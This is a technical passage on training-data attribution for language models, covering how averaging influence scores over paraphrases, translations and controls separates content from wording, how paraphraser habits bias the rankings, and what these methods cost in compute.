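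Reducing influence tied to phrasing helps when tracing where the model learned an idea, but not when checking whether it copied a sentence. Grosse and colleagues ran six famous passages to check that their method could detect memorisation. The averaged target would have made that check less sensitive. Strong matches might still have passed, since the top passage for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 and would keep at least a tenth of that score.

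An investigator can still find the sources of the phrasing by subtracting each document's mean score over the rewordings from its score for the original, then ranking documents by the difference. This difference is 0.10 for document A and 0 for document B.

### Finding a source from its paraphrase

Averaging works only if the paraphrases' gradients share a large enough component to matter. Researchers have looked for something like this shared component by rewording a training example and testing whether gradients still identify the original.

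*Select or Project?* reported 99.3 per cent accuracy on this test, with a model of 1.2 billion parameters and 988 of its fine-tuning examples, each a question with a long answer. One paraphrase changed the question "Can brain cells move?" to "Are brain cells capable of moving?" At the start of the answer, it changed the description of the question from "relatively broad" to "quite extensive". For each paraphrase, the researchers used BM25 to pick the five candidates, which always included the original.

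The task is easier than it looks. The answers had a median length of 369 tokens, and a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase of a text that long keeps its names, its order and many of its words. The candidates came from fewer than 1,000 examples on assorted subjects, so most of the wrong ones were probably about a different subject.

In the second half of the experiment, the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased question, and accuracy fell almost to chance. These answers usually had the same topic as the originals, since they addressed the same questions. A shared topic is therefore not enough, and the gradient of the original must resemble that of the paraphrase because of something more specific in the answer, which could be its claims, wording or structure. The experiment does not show which, because the new answers differed from the originals in all three.

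Restricting the comparison to parts of the network made little difference for paraphrases. Most types of component reached 97 per cent or more on average, and the lowest, one of the attention projections, reached 91.6. For the model's own answers, the best combination of components raised accuracy to about 36 per cent, although the researchers chose it by its accuracy on this task. The middle layers did worst on this task. Grosse and colleagues saw more thematic matches in those layers, but this task requires identifying one particular example, and a layer that represents the theme of an answer is of little use for that.

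In a harder search, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on public text, took three passages from its training data, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one to different degrees. The passages came from a Wikipedia article about a Malaysian band, a CNN piece on Barack Obama's election and a web page about industrial ammonia production. They then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their contribution to each rewritten text. Their own method, In-Run Data Shapley, adds up the product of the two gradients at every training step that used the passage. They compared it with an influence function computed on the last layers of the finished model. The table shows the average rank of the original passage.

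| Version of the passage | In-Run Data Shapley | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, as the answer to a writing task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Significant paraphrase | 32.3 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

The original ranked first for every ordinary paraphrase, out of 320,000 candidates rather than five. But BM25 did just as well, so shared words could explain this result and most of the next row. The "significant" paraphrase of the ammonia passage kept BASF, Carl Bosch, coal tar dyes and the years of both Nobel prizes, and the one about Obama kept a New York Times headline word for word.

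The drop from first place to about 32nd is more informative. With heavier rewriting, the original lost some of its lead under both gradient methods, while the BM25 results hardly changed. This is consistent with part of the gradient score coming from the phrasing and the rest from names and content that survived. But each average covers only three texts. The three ranks that average 32.3 add up to 97, so a single text could account for nearly all of the drop.

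Wang and colleagues draw their main conclusion from the last row. They argue that a passage can contribute to a text that does not resemble it, and that the passage's owner may deserve a share of the royalties. GPT-4 did more than reword the passages in this row. It changed their subjects, replacing the band with a classical violinist who discovers jazz, and the ammonia process with the polio vaccine. But it modeled each text on the original, so the two share more than a topic. For example, the Obama passage and its replacement, about same-sex marriage, both open on the morning after the event with what The New York Times declared. The high ranks could reflect shared structure as much as shared subject matter.

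### Translations and synonyms

Translation removes shared words more thoroughly than paraphrasing does. Grosse and colleagues took two English texts, the shutdown dialogue and a short factual statement about what water is made of, and found the ten most influential English passages for each at four model sizes. They then translated both texts into Korean and Turkish by hand and scored the same passages against the translations. In the model with 810 million parameters, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated completions. Their influence grew at 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters.

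An English passage shares very few strings with a Korean sentence, so any influence it keeps comes almost entirely from the common part, C(z). The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that this part exists and is larger in larger models. It covers only two texts, with ten passages for each, and its scores appear as shades of colour rather than numbers.

The near-zero result for the small model is harder to interpret. The passages ranked highly in English partly because they shared phrases with the English text, so their scores had to fall in Korean. A small model may also know too little Korean to connect it with what it learned in English. If so, the fall reflects that weak connection as well as the effect of phrasing, and two English wordings might share much more than an English and a Korean one.

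Adding translations to a set of rewordings helps to cancel the influence of English phrasing only if the model carries what it has learned from one language to the other. Suppose a set has five English and five Korean texts, and English documents have no influence on the Korean ones. Each English document's mean over the set is then half its mean over the five English texts, so the English documents rank in the same order as they would without the Korean texts. The translations would only bring Korean documents into the ranking.

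Kreer and colleagues perturbed the weights of the language model Pythia-2.8B many times and recorded which individual tokens became easier or harder to predict at the same time. The changes were strongly correlated between "She" and the French "elle", between "3" and "three", and between "objectives" and both "goals" and "motives". So training that helps the model predict one word tends to help it predict other words with the same meaning.

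This partly helps averaging, because a document that uses "goals" can gain credit for a completion that uses "objectives", which is necessary for paraphrases to have influence in common. But the link between "3" and "three" also means that spelling out a number will not fully remove the influence of documents that merely contain it. The evidence is a set of examples the researchers chose to show, and they did not report how often synonyms correlate or how strongly unrelated words do. They checked the method against retraining only on small image classifiers, where it was about as accurate as EK-FAC. Correlation between tokens also does not guarantee correlation between whole sentences.

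### Why these experiments do not test the average

Each of these experiments compares one text with another. *Select or Project?* uses each paraphrase as a separate query, Wang and colleagues average an original's ranks rather than the scores of all documents, and Grosse and colleagues list the scores for each language side by side. Nobody combined the rewordings of a completion into one target, used it to rank the training data, and checked whether documents like A fell in the ranking and documents like B rose.

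Agreement between rewordings cannot stand in for that check, even if it is strong. Let τ² be the variance of C(z) across documents, and assume that C(z) is unrelated to the wording parts. The scores for a single rewording then have variance τ² + σ², and the scores for two rewordings have covariance τ² + ρσ². The investigator can measure both quantities, but there are three unknowns. If the scores have a variance of 1 and two rewordings correlate at 0.6, all of these are possible:

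| τ² (content) | σ² (wording) | ρ | Content's share of the variance after averaging over very many rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0% |

In the last row, the rewordings agree only because they share phrases, so averaging would produce a stable ranking that doesn't reflect content. Retrieving originals with 99.3 per cent accuracy is compatible with any of the three rows. To tell them apart, an investigator needs documents whose relation to the completion is already known, or a model retrained without the documents in question.

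Retraining experiments have supported targets that combine many different texts. Wang and colleagues scored a training set of about 10 billion tokens against a general validation set and removed the roughly 16 per cent of passages with negative scores. A model trained on the rest needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss. By linearity, each score was a sum over all the validation texts, so it had the same algebraic form as a paraphrase average. But the validation texts differed in content, and the experiment showed that the sum identified data that was bad for the model in general. It did not test whether combining texts can separate the content of one statement from its wording.

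## Bias toward the paraphraser's preferred wording

A paraphraser that favours a particular phrase will keep using it, however many rewordings the investigator requests. To separate such habits from phrasing that varies from one rewording to the next, split the wording influence of rewording k into S_q(z), its mean over everything the paraphraser might write, and a remainder Vₖ(z) whose mean is zero:

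Iₖ(z) = C(z) + S_q(z) + Vₖ(z)

As K grows, the average of the remainders shrinks toward zero, but S_q(z) stays the same size and so accounts for the floor in the variance formula.

### What the average rewards

The bias follows from the definition of the target. Adding and subtracting log q(y) inside the expectation gives:

E_{y∼q}[log p(y | x; θ)] = Σ_y q(y) log q(y) − Σ_y q(y) log [q(y) / p(y | x; θ)] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

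H(q) is the paraphraser's entropy, which measures how varied its rewordings are. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over completions is from the paraphraser's and is zero only if the two are identical. The entropy does not depend on the model's weights, so its gradient is zero. A document's score therefore estimates how much the document reduces the divergence. The target reaches its maximum when the model answers the prompt exactly as the paraphraser would, in style as well as content.

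Suppose the content can be stated in only two ways. The paraphraser uses the first 90 per cent of the time, and the model uses both equally often.

| Model's probability of wording 1 | Of wording 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.551 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.876 |

A document that moves the model from the first row to the second raises the target by 0.142, while one that moves it to the third lowers the target by 0.183. Neither document changes the probability that the model expresses the content, which is 1 in every row.

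The same separation works for any number of wordings. Let M be the set of all texts that express the content, and P(M | x; θ) their total probability under the model. If every rewording is faithful, its probability is P(M | x; θ) times the probability that the model chooses that wording from M. Substituting this into the identity gives:

f_q(θ) = log P(M | x; θ) − KL(q ‖ p(· | x, M; θ)) − H(q)

The term log P(M | x; θ) is the log of the summed probability of the wordings in M, and it rises when the model becomes more likely to express the content, whatever the wording. The divergence measures how much the model's distribution over those wordings differs from the paraphraser's. A filter that rejects every change of meaning ensures that the rewordings belong to M, but it does not remove the divergence.

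Fine-tuning on the paraphraser's rewordings would first move the weights in the direction of the gradient of f_q, and there is evidence that this kind of training transfers style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one base model on responses written by Llama and, separately, on responses written by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two models apart 98.9 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy was 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. These training sets covered many subjects, so style was much of what their texts had in common. The texts in a paraphrase set also share the same content, so the gradient should contain both style and content.

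### A stock phrase in six of ten rewordings

In the earlier ranking example, averaging over ten wordings ranked document B, which scored 0.02 on all of them, above a document that matched only one. Now suppose the paraphraser tends to use the phrase "plays a key role in", which appears in six of its ten rewordings. A marketing page that repeats the phrase scores 0.10 on those six and 0 on the other four. Its mean is 0.06, three times that of document B.

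With 100 rewordings, about 60 would contain the phrase and the mean would still be about 0.06. The larger set only makes the wrong ranking more certain. With ten rewordings, B comes first only if fewer than two contain the phrase, and the chance of that is about one in 600 if the paraphraser uses the phrase 60 per cent of the time. With 100, the chance that B comes first is practically zero.

The original completion may not contain the paraphraser's preferred phrase. A marketing page that does contain it can then rank near the top because of the averaging, even though the page has no influence on the exact string. An investigator can detect this by comparing each document's mean score with its score for the original wording. A mean of 0.06 and an original score of 0 suggest that the paraphraser's phrasing produced the match, although the original may instead have worded the idea unusually.

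Counting phrases is a precaution that takes less work. The investigator can list the word sequences that recur across the rewordings but do not carry the content, and replace some of the rewordings that contain them. In this example, the phrase becomes harmless once it occurs in fewer than one fifth of the rewordings, because 0.20 × 0.10 equals document B's score. Counting catches fixed phrases but not subtler habits, such as a preference for long sentences or for putting the cause before the effect.

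### Evidence that paraphrasers have habits

Language models differ recognisably in how they write. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Shuffling the words in each response reduced accuracy only to 88.9 per cent, which suggests that much of the difference is in word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

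Changing the sampling settings has little effect on these habits. Sun and colleagues generated text from one Llama model at five temperatures (a setting that controls randomness), and a classifier identified the temperature only 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Raising the temperature is therefore unlikely to make one paraphraser write like several.

Paraphrasers leave marks of their own style on the text they rewrite, though starting from someone else's text might leave less room for it than answering a prompt does. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers predicted authors' characteristics from texts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. After rewriting, they more often predicted that the author was older and had strong moral concerns, with a large shift for age (1.09 standard deviations) and a moderate one for moral concerns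 (0.61). The authors were the same people in both conditions, so the rewriting caused the shifts.

A paraphraser can also leave traces in a model's internal activity, which gradients depend on. Ardoin and colleagues implanted a signature in a model's output by pushing its activity in a fixed random direction during generation. They trained a detector to distinguish the signed texts from human ones. When they ran only the signed texts through the paraphrase model DIPPER, detection stayed accurate. When they paraphrased the human texts too, detection became slightly less accurate, and they concluded that machine paraphrasing had made human writing look signed.

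Another explanation is that paraphrasing only one side gives the detector an extra clue, since it can use traces of DIPPER as well as the signature, and paraphrasing both sides removes that clue. Under either explanation, DIPPER leaves a mark that the detector picks up. However, the effect was small and the signature was artificial.

Repeated paraphrasing shows how narrow a model's range of wording can be. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The texts began to alternate between two forms, each paraphrase resembling the one two rounds earlier. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate alternated between "serves as a safeguard to prevent" and "acts as a protection to stop". On a scale where 1 means every text exactly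 matches the one two rounds before, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B 0.60.

Investigators can avoid the cycle by generating every paraphrase from the original, but the preferences that cause it presumably affect the first round of paraphrasing too. Wang, Li and colleagues found that as the cycle set in, the models became more confident and their alternative paraphrases less varied.

### Traces of the original writer

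Rewording can also preserve patterns characteristic of the original model. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the five models' responses and trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, it still identified which model had produced the original response 91.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 91.8 per cent when the responses were translated into Chinese and 58.1 per cent when they were summarised in one paragraph.

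In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop with a simpler classifier and newer models. They used responses from eight model families, so guessing the family at random would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Version of the response | All features | Words and characters only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 80.1% |
| One third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 74.4% |
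| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 68.2% |
| Fully paraphrased, with surface cues removed | 55.9% | 53.9% |

For the last row, Modarres and colleagues cut words from the beginning and end of each paraphrase and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy was still more than four times chance.

These experiments identify the source of a text and do not measure the paraphraser's own habits. They are still relevant to attribution because averaging does not remove features that survive every rewording. These features include both content and phrasing that the paraphraser copied. For example, Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as more detailed and Claude's as more concise, and a faithful paraphrase should keep the details. Most of the responses in Modarres and colleagues' data were longer than 50 words, so a one-sentence completion would contain fewer clues of either kind.

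### Other paraphrasers, people and translation

The simplest remedy is to draw equal numbers of rewordings from several unrelated paraphrasers. The combined target is the mean of their targets, so the influence of a habit peculiar to one of M paraphrasers is divided by M. If one paraphraser in three writes "plays a key role in" 60 per cent of the time and the other two never do, the marketing page's mean falls from 0.06 to 0.02, which ties with document B. Adding a fourth paraphraser that never uses the phrase would lower the mean to 0.015.

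Mixing paraphrasers does not remove the habits they share, and models share many. Wang, Li and colleagues alternated among GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B during repeated paraphrasing, and the two-form cycle persisted. They concluded that the models tend toward similar forms of text. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any responses from Grok, then used it to assign Grok's responses to one of the other models. It assigned 82.8 per cent of them to ChatGPT. Models from different companies can therefore write alike, perhaps because they trained on similar data or on each other's output.

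Versions of one model would probably make an even poorer mixture. In Modarres and colleagues' tests on pairs of Llama models, accuracy with all features was only 61 to 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

It is less clear whether the attributed model should be one of the paraphrasers. In his tests of multiple-choice accuracy, Navarro Carranza always used a paraphraser from a different model family, so that no model was given questions in its own style. He acknowledges that the results then reflect both models, since awkward rewrites can look like a weakness in the model under test. In attribution, a paraphraser from another family adds its own preferred wording, but the attributed model is likely to repeat the phrasing that the investigator wants to average out.

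Human writers also have habits of wording, though not those of a single model. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used a fine-tuned language model to infer researchers' native language from their English abstracts, choosing among eight groups that included American and British English. On the oldest abstracts, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.60 for British English to 0.88 for Chinese. Ten rewordings by one person, or by ten people with the same training, could therefore share a lot of phrasing. It is better to ask several people with different backgrounds for a few rewordings each, and to ask them not to polish the text with a language model, which would reintroduce a model's habits.

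Translation removes English stock phrases. The translator's habits then appear in the other language and mostly affect the scores of documents in that language. This helps an investigator who only wants to rank English documents, provided the model transfers enough between the languages for those documents to influence the translations. Translating back into English loses part of this benefit. When Wang, Li and colleagues had a model translate paragraphs back and forth, the texts fell into the same kind of cycle, with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing.

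### Reweighting toward the model's own wording

Another remedy keeps the rewordings but changes their weights, so that each counts according to how often the attributed model would use it:

wₖ ∝ p(yₖ | x; θˢ) / q(yₖ)

The investigator computes the importance weights once, at the model's final parameters θˢ, and then holds them fixed. Dividing by q(yₖ) corrects for the paraphraser's preferences, and multiplying by the model's probability weights each rewording by how likely the model is to produce it. With enough rewordings, the scores approach those for the log of the summed probability, because the divergence between wordings is then at its minimum of zero and contributes no gradient.

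Suppose the model would use the stock phrase 5 per cent of the time, the paraphraser uses it 60 per cent of the time, and the two agree in every other respect. A rewording with the phrase gets a weight proportional to 0.05/0.60, or 0.083, and one without it gets 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. The six rewordings with the phrase, out of the set of ten, together have 5 per cent of the total weight. The marketing page's score falls from 0.06 to 0.005, well below document B's.

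For long texts, small differences per token multiply, as they do in the log of the summed probability, so one text gets nearly all the weight unless q differs in the same way. The effective number of rewordings, 1/Σₖ wₖ², where the weights sum to 1, helps detect this problem. It is 4.4 in the stock-phrase example and close to 1 when a single text dominates.

The method also requires q(yₖ), the probability that the paraphraser would write each text. An investigator can compute this for an open model but not for a human paraphraser, and usually not for a commercial model that does not return token probabilities.

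A compromise is to raise the unnormalised weights to a power between 0, which gives the plain mean, and 1, which gives full reweighting. Nobody appears to have tested any version of this for attribution. Full reweighting also changes the question from which documents support the content across many wordings to which documents make the model express it at all.

### Subtracting a control

The last remedy tries to measure the paraphraser's style and remove it. The investigator chooses a control text with different content, has the same paraphraser reword it K times, and subtracts its average:

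f_con(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(yₖ | x; θ) − (1/K) Σₖ log p(y′ₖ | x′; θ)

Here x′ is the control's prompt and y′₁ to y′_K are its rewordings. Because the influence formula is linear, a document's score is the difference between its two averages. Writing V̄ for the mean of the remainders, and marking the control's terms with a prime:

I_con(z) = [C(z) − C′(z)] + [S_q(z) − S′_q(z)] + [V̄(z) − V̄′(z)]

The style terms cancel if S_q(z) = S′_q(z), meaning the paraphraser's habits give the document the same average influence on both sets. This leaves C(z) − C′(z) plus sampling noise. The difference C(z) − C′(z) equals the content influence C(z) only if the document has no influence on the control's content.

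Suppose the completion concerns coffee and liver disease, and the control concerns walking and sleep. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Coffee average | Walking average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing page with the stock phrase | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Article on coffee and the liver | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Health guide that covers both subjects | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Article on the benefits of walking for sleep | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
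| Article arguing that walking harms sleep | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The subtraction removes the marketing page, as intended, but it also removes the health guide, which supported the completion. It ranks the article about walking and harm to sleep first because that article makes the control less likely, even though the article has nothing to do with coffee.

Using several controls on unrelated subjects limits this problem. With ten controls, only one of them about walking, the health guide would score 0.027 and the article on harm to sleep 0.003. The marketing page would stay at 0 as long as the stock phrase is equally common in all the controls. More controls also reduce the added noise. If the remainders are independent and equally variable, one control doubles their variance in the final score, while ten controls, each with K rewordings, raise it by only 10 per cent.

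Matching the style is harder. If the phrase appears in only three of ten control rewordings, the marketing page still has 0.03 left after the subtraction and outranks the coffee article. Doubling the control's weight would cancel the phrase's effect, but it would also double the influence of the control's content and overcorrect any of the paraphraser's habits that were already balanced. The paraphraser is more likely to use the same phrases when the control is on a closely related subject, since "may lower the risk of" suits most health findings but few recipes. However, such a control is also more likely to share content with the completion, and subtracting its score would remove the effect of that shared content too.

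Contrastive targets have worked in a related setting. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the training sentences that teach a model grammar without showing the construction being tested. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Their target used pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". For each pair, they subtracted the log-probability of the incorrect sentence from that of the correct one to get a margin m, then computed the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). They averaged this loss over 307 to 462 pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena.

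Dai and colleagues then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction and retrained from scratch, with the same initial weights and order of data. For every phenomenon and in all five models, this lowered accuracy on new pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs lowered accuracy less.

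The effects were also specific. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by a median of only 0.3. So the target did not simply select sentences that are good for the model in general. This would be expected if the parts that the paired sentences share had cancelled. But unlike Sindlinger and colleagues' study, the experiment did not include a comparison with a target that used only the correct sentences, so it does not show how much the subtraction contributed.

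The pairs in these studies also match much more closely than a paraphrase set and its control could. The two sentences about Victoria differ in one word, so their subject and most of their phrasing cancel. The texts about coffee and walking have different subjects by design, and only their style is supposed to cancel. The logistic loss is also poorly suited to unrelated texts. Its gradient contains the factor σ(−m), which reduces the weight of pairs that the model already gets right. The factor is about 0.00005 at m = 10 and almost 1 at m = −10. With unrelated texts, the margin m mostly reflects length and subject, so this weighting is arbitrary. The plain difference avoids it.

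### Repeating the ranking with another paraphraser

An investigator can test whether the choice of paraphraser matters by changing it and recomputing the ranking. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports an analogous test from interpretability, the field that tries to explain models' internal workings. In the procedure they examined, one language model describes what a feature inside another model responds to, and a scoring model rates how well the description predicts the feature's activity. The researchers reworded each description three times and checked whether the ratings stayed the same. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from stable differences between features.

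The wordings came first from Gemini Flash and then, in a smaller test, from GPT-4o mini. The table shows how reliable four ways of rating the descriptions are.

| Rating method | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the feature's strength on each token | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Pick out the texts that activate the feature | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Judge whether the marked tokens activate it | 0.24 | 0.33 |
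| Check whether strong activity is specific to the concept | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Changing the paraphraser raised reliability for two methods and lowered it for the other two. The confidence intervals overlap in every row, so the differences may be due to chance. The study did not involve training-data attribution, and Gemini Flash was also the scoring model throughout. The result is still useful for attribution because it shows that similar texts can receive different scores. The Gemini paraphrases had an average embedding similarity above 0.94, yet one of the rating methods was unreliable on them. Comparing the two sets of paraphrases with each other therefore can't replace comparing the rankings they produce.

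The attribution check needs three paraphrase sets. Two come independently from the first paraphraser, and the third comes from people or from a paraphraser in a different model family. All three should have the same number of rewordings, pass the same filters and keep the same facts. The investigator ranks the same training documents with each set and counts how many of the top 100 documents each pair of rankings shares.

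Comparing the two sets from the first paraphraser shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. If their rankings share 85 of the top 100 documents, but each shares only 50 with the ranking from the other paraphraser, the paraphraser's habits probably account for much of the difference. If the first two rankings share only 50, the investigator should add rewordings before drawing conclusions about habits.

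Thresholds from other fields may be too lenient. Van der Ben and colleagues call a selection stable if the overlap is at least twice what chance would produce, which is reasonable for a few hundred features. In a search of a million documents, two random lists of 100 would share about 0.01 documents on average, so a single shared document would pass. Correlations over the whole training set can also mislead, because they depend heavily on documents with almost no influence. Comparing scores only on documents that reach the top 100 in any of the rankings is more informative.

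The investigator should look closely at documents whose rank changes with the paraphraser. If the marketing page falls from near the top to the bottom, and the first paraphraser's rewordings contain the page's stock phrase, that phrase clearly caused the high rank. A document that stays near the top under both paraphrasers may still be there because of a phrase they both use, so the investigator should also check which words in the rewordings produce its score.

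## What the averaging costs

Ranking pretraining documents against 20 rewordings takes almost the same amount of compute as ranking them against one text, provided the investigator averages the gradients of the rewordings first. The investigator makes and filters the rewordings, runs each one forward and backward through the model to get its gradient, corrects for curvature, and scans the training documents, computing a gradient for each. The first two steps take longer as K, the number of rewordings, grows. The correction and the scan do not, because the influence formula is linear and the investigator can apply it once to the averaged gradient, which is a single vector.

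*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) scored each training example against each evaluation example, then averaged the scores. To save memory and time, it compressed every evaluation gradient to a rank-4 approximation. Averaging the gradients first would have taken less compute and, in exact arithmetic, given the same scores.

### A worked budget

Suppose an investigator wants 20 rewordings of 200 tokens each. Mahaut and colleagues kept about eight of every ten candidates, which suggests writing 25, though a larger share of long completions would probably be rejected. For the scan, the table assumes at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, the scale Grosse and colleagues used.

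| Step | Amount | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Write candidates | 25 texts | 5,000 |
| Test equivalence in both directions | 50 tests on pairs of texts | 20,000 |
| Compute gradients of the rewordings | 20 texts | 4,000 |
| Correct for curvature | 1 vector | – |
| Scan training documents | 10 million sequences | 5.12 billion |

The rewordings total 4,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the tokens in the scan, and the same model processes both. Each rewording also includes the prompt, but a 300-token prompt would raise the total only to 10,000 tokens. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that computing and compressing one gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of a second. At that rate, 20 rewordings take five seconds and 10 million documents take 29 days.

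EK-FAC fits its curvature approximation once, and each correction then needs only matrix multiplications. Averaging before correcting saves more computation with older iterative solvers, which can take thousands of steps per correction, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

The rewordings make up a larger share of the work when the training set is small. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 2,048 passages of 512 tokens each, or about a million tokens. Rewordings totalling 4,000 tokens would be 0.4 per cent of that. Human checking may then take the most time, at 50 minutes if a person spends two minutes on each of 25 candidates.

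### Where the cost grows with K

A full gradient of the 1.2-billion-parameter model in *Select or Project?* occupies 4.7 GB, so storing 20 separately would take 94 GB. The investigator can avoid this by adding each gradient to a running total and then deleting the gradient.

An investigator can also store each rewording's gradient compactly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe storing a layer's gradient as two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs at each token and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices take less space than the full gradient if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens. One 200-token rewording takes a tenth of the space, but all 20 together take about twice the space of one full gradient. If the investigator needs only the average, keeping a running total still takes less space.

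To scale each rewording's gradient to length one, the investigator must compute each gradient separately, but can still add the scaled results to a running total. Kim and colleagues explain that LESS compares gradients by cosine so that long answers do not dominate, and the same reasoning applies to long rewordings. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise gradients after applying a curvature correction. Doing this for each rewording would take K corrections, but still only one scan. Normalising only the finished average would divide every document's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

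*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library that already has settings for unit normalisation and for averaging the gradients of several queries.

Keeping a separate score for each rewording makes it possible to estimate uncertainty. If a document's scores have a standard deviation of s across K independent rewordings, the standard error of their mean is s/√K. This accounts for random variation in the rewordings but not for the paraphraser's systematic tendencies. Storing 20 scores for each of 10 million documents takes only 800 MB, but computing them during the scan requires keeping 20 corrected gradients in memory.

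Scanning with the average and then scoring only the top 100 documents on each rewording takes less compute. Those documents contain about 51,000 tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the number in the full scan. Using new rewordings for the second step also helps, because some documents will have reached the top 100 partly because they matched the first set by chance.

Validation by retraining requires evaluating every rewording on every retrained model. Quirke and colleagues tested several attribution methods on 50 texts with 400 retrained models. With 20 rewordings of 200 tokens for each text, each model would process 200,000 tokens, and all 400 would process 80 million. For a fine-tuning set like Chen and colleagues', 200,000 tokens is about a fifth of one pass through the data, although evaluation takes less compute per token than training because it needs no backward pass.

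### Sharing the scan

Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. They avoid the repetition by batching queries. A training document's gradient does not depend on the query, so they compute it once and take its dot product with many query gradients.

Memory limits batch size because only a handful of full gradients fit, and reading them from disk is slower than recomputing them. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced each layer's corrected query gradient with a rank-32 approximation. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the approximation takes one sixty-fourth of the space, so hundreds of queries fit in memory.

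A paraphrase average takes one place in the batch, while scoring 20 rewordings separately takes 20. A batch with 200 places can therefore hold 200 averaged completions, or ten completions if every rewording gets its own score. Comparing three paraphrase sets to check the paraphraser takes three places and no extra scan.

However, compression may lose more detail from an average than from a single text. Before the curvature correction, the rank of a layer's gradient is at most the number of tokens, which is 200 for one rewording and 4,000 for the set, again ignoring the prompt. Compressing each rewording separately would preserve more detail but take up the extra places. Nobody appears to have measured the difference.

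Researchers disagree about how much rank-32 compression matters even for single texts. Grosse and colleagues found the error negligible. Sindlinger and colleagues compared query batching with two schemes that compress gradients by random projection. The two schemes had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.75 with batching. The comparison covered just 16 sentence pairs per grammatical construction, and it used the difference between the scores of two similar sentences, which may magnify small errors. Among the top ten documents, batching found the relevant construction at most 6 percentage points less often than the best scheme.

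The alternative is to compress and store the training gradients. For the 32-billion-parameter model, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* reduces each gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB, so 10 million documents would need 1.2 terabytes instead of 624 petabytes. The investigator can then add rewordings without another scan. As *LoRIF* (2026) points out, building such an index still takes a gradient pass over all the documents, so it is worthwhile only if the index is used repeatedly.

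### Averages in MAGIC

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for differentiating through the training run, starts from the gradient of f at the final weights and works backward step by step, adding up how each training example affected the result. Averaging f over paraphrases changes that starting gradient but not the rest of the procedure.

A paraphrase average counts as one measurement, however many rewordings it contains. Scoring 20 rewordings separately would take 60 to 100 times as much compute as training the model, since each backward run takes several times as much as training. Ilyas and Engstrom note that the compute MAGIC needs rises in proportion to the number of measurements, while the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant.

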